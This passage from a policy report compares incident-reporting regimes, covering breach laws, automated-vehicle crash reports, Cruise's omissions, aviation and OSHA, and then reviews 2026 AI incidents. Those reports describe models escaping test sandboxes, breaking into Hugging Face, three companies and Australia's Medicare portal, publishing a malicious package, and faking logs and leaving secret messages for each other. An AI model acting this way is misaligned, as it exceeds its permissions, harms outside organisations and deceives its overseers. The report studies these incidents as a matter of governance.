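Like the American breach counts, the number of notifications depends on how many breaches occur and how many of them companies detect and report. Suppose companies suffer 1,000 breaches, notice half and report half of those, for 250 notifications. The next year they suffer 800, notice 60% and report 65% of those. Notifications rise by a quarter, to 312, although breaches have fallen by a fifth. A law that improves prevention, detection and compliance could easily produce more reports for years.

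A falling count of breaches is just as ambiguous. Thaw studied 2,107 publicly known breaches at American organisations from 2000 to 2010 and found that the number rose until about mid-2008 and then declined. Thaw interprets the decline as better security, assuming that by then every organisation knew its duties and reported in good faith. But the number could also have fallen because some organisations had learned how to avoid reporting. In healthcare and finance, the decline was too small to rule out chance.

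Comparisons between countries have similar problems. A country with many notifications per head may have worse security, stricter regulators or companies that report trivial mistakes. DLA Piper notes that changes in how some authorities record notifications altered the country rankings.

### Too few reports and too many

American data suggest that many breaches go unreported. Nieuwesteeg estimates that state laws raised the number of notifications by at least 50%, yet fewer than 0.05% of American companies notified a breach over eight years. In a British survey, 88% of companies said they had experienced data theft in 2009 alone. Amir and colleagues compare the about 300 attacks that listed companies disclosed from 2010 to 2015 with the more than 20,000 breaches that Verizon, a telecommunications company, counted in the American private sector.

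The gaps in both comparisons are so wide that some under-reporting seems very likely, but its extent is unknown because neither comparison measures how often companies break the law. Most American companies are small and hold little data, and the British survey may have attracted companies that had suffered breaches. Verizon's count includes companies without publicly traded shares, and many thefts fall outside the notification laws.

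Companies that do send notices may still play down the danger. Bisogni (2016), in *Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws*, examined 445 notices from 2014 and recommends stricter rules on their content to prevent this. Bisogni also wants notices to state when the breach happened and when the company detected it, so that customers know how urgently they need to act.

European regulators also face over-reporting. DLA Piper describes them as inundated with notifications and keen to concentrate on the serious ones, which helps to explain the proposal to raise the threshold. Companies can easily over-report minor breaches and under-report serious ones. Telling a regulator in confidence about a misdirected e-mail carries little risk and protects a company from a fine, while reporting a major intrusion may lead to publicity and lawsuits.

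### What regulators punish

European regulators imposed about €1.2 billion in GDPR fines in the year DLA Piper surveyed, but the largest fines were not for bad security or late breach notices. Meta received the record fine, €1.2 billion in 2023, for transferring personal data to the United States, and a €530 million fine in 2025 was for transfers to China.

Fines for late notification have been much smaller than the €10 million that the GDPR allows even for small companies. The Irish regulator fined Twitter €450,000 for notifying it late and documenting the breach poorly, and the Dutch regulator fined Booking.com €475,000 for notifying it 22 days late. Both fines were less than 5% of that maximum. If the online shop in the earlier example expected a fine of €475,000, staying silent would be cheaper on average if the chance of discovery was below about 89%, compared with 29% at the maximum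 fine.

European courts add less to the cost of a breach than American ones. Ireland's Supreme Court said in 2025 that people who claim only for distress should expect "very, very modest" compensation. Large groups of claimants could still make a breach expensive. DLA Piper expects more such claims after the English Court of Appeal ruled that claimants don't have to show that their harm reached a minimum level of seriousness.

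Fines for poor security have sometimes been much larger than fines for late notices. In 2025 the British regulator fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a 2023 attack in which hackers stole millions of people's information. Capita had failed to stop the hackers from gaining wider access and moving through its network, had responded badly to security alerts and had tested its defences too little. In Germany, the federal data protection commissioner fined a telecommunications company €30 million for weak identity checks that could have let criminals misuse customers' phone accounts. That investigation began with information from outside the company, without any breach notification.

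## Evidence from accident reporting in transport, medicine and industry

Safety regulators have long required companies to report crashes, drug reactions and workplace injuries. These duties resemble AI incident reporting more closely than breach notification does, because the harm is often physical and the report goes to an agency that can order changes. Regulators use the reports to find dangers they would otherwise miss, but there is little evidence that the duty to report makes companies safer. The best evidence that publicity improves safety comes from American workplaces, where inspectors found the violations, so employers couldn't avoid publicity by staying silent.

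### Crashes of automated vehicles

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, ordered 108 companies to report certain crashes, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers self-driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays attentive.

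A crash counts if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to its end, so it still counts if the system handed control back to the driver just before the impact. The company doesn't have to decide whether the system was to blame. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, a developer has to report an incident only if it suspects that its model was responsible.

The deadline starts when the company has notice of the crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines notice broadly, so that a press report, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit is enough even if the company hasn't verified the facts. That version took effect in June 2025 and relaxed several of the earlier requirements:

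| Most serious result of the crash | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| A death, hospital treatment, or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | One day, with an update after ten days | Five days |
| An airbag deployment | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Five days | Five days for self-driving systems, no report for driver assistance |
| Lesser damage, self-driving systems only | Monthly | Monthly, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000 or the crash meets certain other conditions |

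NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline because the faster reports had been of little use. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that officials often didn't follow up for several days, and that most companies contacted the agency directly about the worst crashes anyway. Companies had complained that they needed staff on call every weekend, and some commenters said that hurried reports were more likely to be wrong. AI laws with deadlines of one or two days could have the same problem if no official is ready to act on the reports.

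The reports are cheap to file. NHTSA expects about 9,600 a year from 110 companies, at a total labour cost of $2.4 million, or roughly $250 a report. A company that fails to report fully and truthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. California's maximum penalty for an AI developer is $1 million per violation.

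NHTSA also publishes the reports, which neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 provides for. Anyone can download a file with the company's name, the vehicle's model and a description of each crash. Companies can claim confidentiality for only three items: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. NHTSA reasons that the public can already get most of the other information from police and crash databases.

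### Why the crash counts are hard to use

The published counts don't show which company is safest, because the order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far they travel. Suppose one company reports 100 crashes over 50 million miles and another reports 20 over five million. The first has five times as many crashes, but the second crashes twice as often per mile. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) concludes that the data are useful for spotting incidents but can't be used to compare safety without more information. If customers judged companies by the raw counts, they would punish the largest operators even if smaller ones were more careless.

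The counts also depend on how much crash data a company receives. Self-driving vehicles usually record and transmit a lot of data, so their operators hear about crashes quickly. Many cars with driver assistance are privately owned and transmit little, so the manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner complains. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with better data may report more crashes for that reason alone. A company has to pass on new information it receives after its first report, but it doesn't have to look for any. This gives companies the same incentive to avoid looking that Arlen described for corporate crime, although car makers also want the data to improve their products.

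Tesla's crash reports show that reporting quality can vary even under a public system. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) says that Tesla filed many reports several months or more after the crashes. According to Claims Journal (2025), Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and told NHTSA that it had fixed the problem. NHTSA opened an audit to check this.

Tesla has also used the confidentiality exceptions heavily. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, found that the company had withheld the written description in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none. In May 2026 Tesla released the descriptions of 17 crashes involving its robotaxis. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reports that most were not the automated system's fault. But at least two happened while people were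 driving the cars remotely (Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*), which a count of crashes would not have shown.

NHTSA calls the reports a primary source of information about possible defects in these systems. Its older rules were less useful because manufacturers reported deaths only after someone alleged a defect, and then only quarterly. But no one knows whether the reporting order has reduced crashes. It applied to all the named companies at once, so researchers can't compare companies that had to report with companies that didn't, as they did with state breach laws. The earlier crash data are also too patchy for a before-and-after comparison.

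### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres) at up to 7 miles per hour.

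A review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise commissioned and published in January 2024, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, including some who briefed officials that day. According to the review, Cruise's staff meant to play a video of the whole incident and let officials ask questions. Connection problems probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud.

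Cruise left the dragging out of its written reports too. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that neither the one-day nor the ten-day report described what the taxi did after its first stop. Cruise added this only on 3 November, a month after the crash. However, it had sent NHTSA the full video on the first day, and the agency says it discovered the omission by watching it, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024). The written account alone would have misled NHTSA. An AI law that requires only a short description, as California's does, relies heavily on the developer's choice of what to describe.

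Two Californian agencies took longer to find out about the dragging. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles says the video it saw on 3 October ended at the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency (California DMV, 2023). It received the full video ten days later, after asking for it. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, got an incomplete account by telephone and the full video on 19 October, according to its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023). Leaving something out is riskier for a company that reports to several agencies, because the agencies can compare what they were told.

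Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence didn't establish an intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and a preoccupation with correcting news stories that said Cruise's taxi had caused the first collision. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

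### Which costs came from the duty to report

Cruise's fines for the omissions came to about $2.1 million: a $1.5 million civil penalty from NHTSA, a $500,000 criminal fine and $112,500 to the CPUC. Cruise had first offered the CPUC $75,000, but the CPUC asked why it shouldn't pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full story (Claims Journal, 2024).

The three fines were small for Cruise, which lost $3.48 billion in 2023 (Wessling, *GM will no longer fund Cruise’s robotaxi development* (2024)). It lost as much as the fines combined about every five hours. Cruise also paid the injured pedestrian $8 million in a settlement (SFist, *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident* (2024)). The settlement was for her injury, and she could have sued whether or not Cruise had to report the crash.

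Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. On 24 October 2023 the motor-vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for its driverless service (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country. The suspension order for the testing permit gives two reasons. The taxi's attempt to pull over suggested that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely after hitting someone, and Cruise's failure to disclose the attempt had made it harder for the department to judge that risk.

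The department could have used the first reason even if Cruise had described everything on 3 October. It had the full video for 11 days before it suspended the permits, which suggests that the video alone wasn't enough to prompt the suspension, though officials may have needed time to study it. Quinn Emanuel calls the suspension the direct result of a "self-inflicted wound", meaning the way Cruise handled its regulators. But Cruise and GM were both clients of the firm, as the law professor Bryant Walker Smith points out (Smith (2024)), and bad communication is a less damaging explanation than a dangerous car for a company that sells self-driving technology. A candid report might have saved the permits or might have shortened the suspension, and the evidence doesn't show which.

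GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and cost of development and growing competition. Cruise had by then had operating losses of more than $10 billion since 2016 (Michigan Public, 2024), so the business might have failed even without the crash. But GM had cut its spending on Cruise after the crash.

The reporting duty accounts for the fines and for part of the suspension, but the suspension was so expensive because Cruise needed a permit to operate. California's AI law doesn't require a permit that the state could suspend. The closest European equivalent to suspending a permit is the Commission's disputed power to restrict a model.

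The crash led to safety changes. Cruise recalled its vehicles to correct the software and created the post of chief safety officer. At least 12 people left the company, including the chief executive. NHTSA's consent order also required Cruise to report for two years on its software updates, traffic violations and safety benchmarks, and on the miles its vehicles travelled, which the general order doesn't require. An investigation of a serious injury might have led to the recall even without a reporting duty, but the extra reporting requirements resulted directly from Cruise's incomplete reports.

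### Confidential reports in aviation

The United States collects information about aviation near misses by promising not to use it against the person who reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, can send NASA an account of what happened. NASA removes the names, adds the account to a public database and warns the industry if it finds a hazard.

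The protection from penalties is limited. If a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA can still record a violation, but it normally waives the fine or licence suspension. The waiver doesn't apply to accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or to anyone with another violation in the past five years. Reporting an honest mistake therefore carries little risk for a pilot, and it can spare them a penalty if the FAA hears of the mistake from air traffic control.

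In Kaplow and Shavell's model, this waiver would be a very large discount for confessing, which could weaken the incentive to avoid mistakes. Pilots have a stronger incentive than a fine, because they are on board. An AI developer's managers don't face the physical consequences of an incident in the same way, so a similar waiver for developers would weaken deterrence more.

It is also hard to measure how much the NASA system has improved safety. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have improved as well. The number of reports is as ambiguous here as it is for data breaches.

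### What mandatory and voluntary channels capture

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, rail, pesticides and healthcare. It distinguishes systems meant for learning from systems meant to hold companies accountable, and finds that few do both. People volunteer less information if the agency that reads their reports might fine them. Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants both learning and accountability may need separate systems.

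Mandatory rules usually require companies that the regulator has identified in advance to report serious harm. NHTSA's order requires reports of crashes, but not of a self-driving car narrowly missing a cyclist. Voluntary systems can collect such near misses and can take reports from people whom a duty on companies would leave out. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers.

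Voluntary reporting can work very well. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimates that the FAA's systems received reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, though reporting was voluntary for most of them. But these collisions are rarely anyone's fault. The rate would probably be much lower for events that reveal a mistake, and lower still for those that could drive away a company's customers.

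Reports from different people also add incidents and details that others miss. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the wildlife reports and added details to another 7% that also came from other sources. In a study of an emergency department, medical staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients, relatives and the hospital's risk managers helped to identify some. Under MedWatch, the US medicines regulator's reporting programme, manufacturers must report certain reactions, and doctors and patients may also report them. A developer's report of an AI incident can't be checked against other people's reports unless employees, customers or victims can also report.

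Wei and Heim's review compares how reporting systems are designed, not how many accidents they prevent, so it can't show that separate systems work best. It also leaves out security incidents, in which outsiders compromise a model, so it offers little guidance on the theft of model weights.

### Publicising violations at work

The strongest evidence for public exposure comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace-safety rules. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about employers with large penalties, usually at least $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared what happened around employers just above this cutoff and just below it. An employer with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, except that OSHA publicises only the first.

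After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Injuries also fell. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. This effect is far larger than any study has found for breach notices, and it occurred at firms the press release didn't mention, as the economic argument for publicity predicts.

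A press release may also have reminded nearby employers of the rules or led them to expect an inspection, so shame may not explain the whole effect. More importantly, it announced what an inspector had found, so it gave the employer no reason to withhold a report or look less carefully for hazards. A law that publicises a company's own reports gives the company a reason to do both. To get the benefit that Johnson measured, an AI regulator would have to publish its own findings from audits or investigations, and the AI Office may not have enough skilled staff to produce them.

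### When there are only a few companies

Both the confidential and the public approach would work differently among the five to 15 companies that may fall under the EU's systemic-risk rules. NASA can hide a pilot's identity among hundreds of thousands of others. If an AI Office bulletin described an escaped agent at an unnamed company, competitors could often guess which one. Removing the identifying details might also remove the technical lesson. Confidential reports from employees would have the same problem if only a small team had worked on the model.

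Publicizing AI incidents would achieve less than publicizing workplace violations does. Local employers learned from OSHA's press releases about nearby violations they might not otherwise have heard of. The leading AI developers already follow each other closely and would hear about a public incident within hours. They could still learn something new from an official finding, such as which safeguard had failed and whether the regulator considered the failure negligent.

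One advantage of a small industry is that officials could investigate every serious report. NHTSA receives thousands of crash reports a year and can follow up on only a few. With perhaps a few dozen AI incidents, a regulator could ask for the logs each time instead of relying on the developer's summary. The regulator would need those logs more than NHTSA did, because when an agent escapes inside a company's network, there is no injured pedestrian and no second agency with a copy of the evidence.

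## Which AI incidents were reported in 2026

None of the eight best-documented AI incidents of 2026 became public because of a reporting law. Hugging Face announced a break-in it had suffered, and OpenAI reported that incident under the AI Act only after Hugging Face had published its notice. Outside researchers exposed two other incidents, and a newspaper exposed another. Australia's prime minister revealed one after a late warning from OpenAI, and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the other three.

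In each case a model did something its developer hadn't intended, usually during a test. The incidents are therefore evidence about loss of control, or something close to it, but not about how developers report misuse or stolen weights.

| Incident | When it happened | Who discovered it, and when | Notice to authorities | Publication | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Hugging Face, during the attack; OpenAI, 18 or 19 July | Law enforcement by 16 July, from Hugging Face; the Commission by 21 July, from OpenAI | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | Article 55, disputed |
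| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | The Commission by 30 July | Anthropic, 30 July | Article 55, disputed |
| OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki | Spring | Outside researchers, date unclear | Date withheld; news outlets disagree on whether OpenAI filed a report | By early September; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Article 55, unclear |
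| OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a software registry | May | Outside researchers, date unclear | No formal report to the AI Office by 18 September | The researchers, 11 September | Article 55, unclear |
| An OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Services Australia, 10 September | The prime minister, 24 September | No dedicated Australian AI law |
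| Google's Gemini broke into three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | *The Wall Street Journal*, by 18 September | No clear US duty |
| An Anthropic model sent police a false tip | July | Anthropic, late September | Philadelphia police, early October | Anthropic, October | No clear US duty |
| An Anthropic model filed 20 visa applications | May and August | Anthropic, date unclear | US government, date unclear | Anthropic, October | No clear US duty |

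In the table, "disputed" means that lawyers disagree about whether Article 55 of the AI Act covers models that escape from tests. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires developers to report such breakouts, and that none of the breakouts so far has clearly met the thresholds in state laws.

Two other incidents are less well documented. Meta disclosed a breakout of its own within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, refers to an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The attempt occurred in July while the UK AI Security Institute was testing an Anthropic model, and the institute has published its own analysis.

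### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. It kept them in a sandbox, a test environment with tightly restricted connections to other systems. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) dates the models' escape to around 9 July and their attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. The models were looking for the answers to their test. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (OECD, 2026), an automatically written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that they also got into four other platforms.

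Hugging Face caught and stopped the intruders, which were OpenAI models, without knowing whose they were. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face published a security notice on 16 July, saying it had told law enforcement. OpenAI did not find evidence of the models' escape until 18 or 19 July, and it disclosed on 21 July that they were its own.

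Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public", as Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In OpenAI's case, "public" must refer to its own announcement, because Hugging Face had published its notice five days earlier. If the officials were right, OpenAI told the Commission within about three days of finding the evidence, which is within the Code of Practice's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches.

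Both companies contacted the Commission in July, days before the AI Office gained the power to issue fines on 2 August, so neither was avoiding an immediate penalty. They may still have wanted to start on good terms with the office.

It is harder to establish whether OpenAI could have known sooner. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The review therefore left out much of what an official would need to judge whether OpenAI reported on time.

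The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complains that almost everything known about the incident comes from the company responsible. It also argues that OpenAI had a duty to report the incident because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. The Next Web reports that OpenAI says an unreleased research model was chiefly responsible.

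### Anthropic's search through 141,006 test runs

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, models broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest break-in was in April.

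The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, an outside security firm, supplied the test environment. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

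In the most serious incident, a model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data, and it continued after identifying the target as real. A second model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. A third model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure to align the models, although it concedes that the second model did not behave ideally.

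Once Anthropic looked, it moved quickly:

- 23 July: it began the review and stopped all its cybersecurity tests.
- 24 July: it identified the three incidents.
- 27 July: it contacted Irregular and the three organisations.
- 30 July: it published its account.

It had reached two of the organisations by then, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Without the review, everyone involved might have remained unaware of the April break-ins. *Deviant Machines* noted, however, that the review's first scan missed a fourth incident.

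Such events would be hard for a regulator to find by spot checks. An auditor who picked 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. To find them reliably, an auditor would have to search nearly all of the records or make the developer do it.

### Australia waited 84 days for a warning

The Hugging Face incident also led OpenAI to review its earlier training and testing, and it found an intrusion into an Australian government website. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending had tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), it got into another agency's website, Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled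 in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the message about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September.

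The agent had read both public and non-public files. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Albanese likewise said nobody believed at that stage that it had accessed personal information. A law covering only leaks of personal data would therefore have been little help.

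OpenAI later said it had wanted to finish its investigation before sending a full account, but should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) cites a *Guardian* report that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. Marles said Altman didn't mention the breach.

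The public announcement came 98 days after the intrusion. Up to 55 of those days passed before OpenAI noticed the intrusion, at least 29 more before it told anyone in Australia, and another 14 while the government worked out what to do. A five-day limit starting on 12 August would have required OpenAI to report the intrusion by 17 August, which would have shortened the total by 24 days, or about a quarter. The government was also slow, and some of its staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

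A reporting deadline would have saved even less time in Anthropic's cases, because the company took about three months to discover the earliest break-ins and three days to contact the victims.

### The false police tip and the visa forms

In July, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The police complained that detecting and reporting the tip took roughly two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic knew about it.

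In the other episode, Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy didn't load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself told the government about the applications.

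Neither event caused much damage, and both fell far short of the death, injury or catastrophic risk that triggers mandatory reporting under California's law. They are still useful to a regulator, because a model that mistakes a real form for a practice one could make the same mistake where it would do more harm. Under a law with a high threshold, officials hear about such events only if the developer volunteers them.

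### What outsiders revealed

OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on an abandoned German-language wiki for about two months in the spring, writing roughly 18,000 posts. The Next Web reports that outside researchers discovered the activity, which neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had caught. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the models had acted in ways the company didn't intend. Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks before they said anything.

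News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the AI Office. The Next Web, citing Reuters, says Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that a report had arrived but wouldn't say when OpenAI sent it. Euractiv wrote on 18 September, after The Next Web's article, that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in but not the wiki incident. Both outlets refer to the same Commission warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so one of them may have misunderstood which incident the report concerned. Even if OpenAI filed a report on the wiki incident, nobody outside the company and the Commission can tell whether it was late.

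RubyGems is an online registry from which programmers download software. Independent researchers said on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it couldn't confirm the attempt to exploit the flaw. A European Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

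Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. That would be consistent with OpenAI reporting the Hugging Face break-in, which clearly damaged another company, but not the RubyGems event. Weaker penalties can't explain the difference, since the AI Office could impose fines by September but not in July. OpenAI may also have been right that nothing serious happened at RubyGems. Outsiders can't check this, and the AI Office gets no report to check when a developer decides that an event isn't serious.

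Google's Gemini models broke into three companies in May during another test by Irregular. *The Wall Street Journal* made this public in September, and Google confirmed it. Irregular had apparently misconfigured the test, and Gemini reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public about the break-ins and did so only when the newspaper asked for comment. The break-ins were four months old by then, which suggests that Google learned of them in late July. Anthropic contacted Irregular about its own incidents on 27 July, so Irregular may have found Google's while looking into those, but this is a guess based on the dates.

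Sabin (2026) points out in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google was one of the few leading AI developers that hadn't disclosed a security lapse by the time the story appeared. An announcement in August would have put Google alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which ought to have reduced the embarrassment. Google still didn't make one, so competitors' disclosures evidently don't persuade every company to follow.

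### Information requests, but no formal proceedings yet

McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* that, two days before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies and had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The hiring could bring the office's safety unit closer to the 100 people the Code's drafters wanted, though some of the new staff may not work on safety. The whistleblower channel may matter more for unreported incidents, because it doesn't depend on the developer's view of what is serious.

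On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Each was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their Article 55 duties (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The more than 30 recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). With so many recipients, the requests look like general supervision rather than an accusation against any of them.

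The AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about their break-ins. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but according to Euronews, as cited by Constantin, the office found the documents insufficient. It wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations based in the EU.

The Commission had not opened formal proceedings. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Several accounts nevertheless call this an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said on 14 October that the EU was investigating the two companies, and Fischer and Presta wrote in late November that the AI Office had opened an investigation. The word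 is fair in its everyday sense, since officials were asking questions about particular events.

That was still the position on 6 December. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January, and said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. Such a case would concern how the companies ran their tests, so a company could lose even if it had reported everything on time.

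The requests show the office can follow up. It asked about incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had told it about and then made public. The reporting duty would be easier to credit if the office had also acted on an event it knew about only from a report, but there is no public example of that.

### Below California's threshold

California's officials took no such steps under SB 53, the state's reporting law. Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" of the law, Mission Local reports. The office later added that the law isn't meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. According to Mission Local, SB 53 also didn't cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the one involving the German wiki.

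Snow's conclusion may have been premature. The break-in could qualify only under SB 53's category for deceptive models, and LawAI, a legal research group, finds it unclear whether it met all the conditions. About two weeks after the hearing, METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much like deceiving the developer. California would still have needed evidence of a materially increased catastrophic risk, so Snow may still have been right.

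A state attorney general can ask questions without an incident report, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the break-in. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Because no incident is known to have triggered the law, officials have little evidence of whether developers are fully complying or are missing or withholding reportable incidents.

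### Washington and Canberra

The US federal government reacted most strongly to Anthropic's October disclosures, although those incidents were among the mildest. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a disclosure process. A day later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents.

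Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like what the guidance calls a control incident, because the model crossed a boundary on its own and the definition doesn't require harm to anyone outside the company. The guidance also gives developers channels for reporting near misses. It would therefore cover far more of the events in the table than California's law does, but developers don't have to follow it, and the task force's demand isn't a statute.

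Australia set up a task force and ordered a rapid review by government agencies. The Medicare incident has strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. The documents tabled in parliament suggest that such a law should say where a developer must send its report, because OpenAI's warning went to an inbox that nobody was watching overnight.

### How much the law revealed

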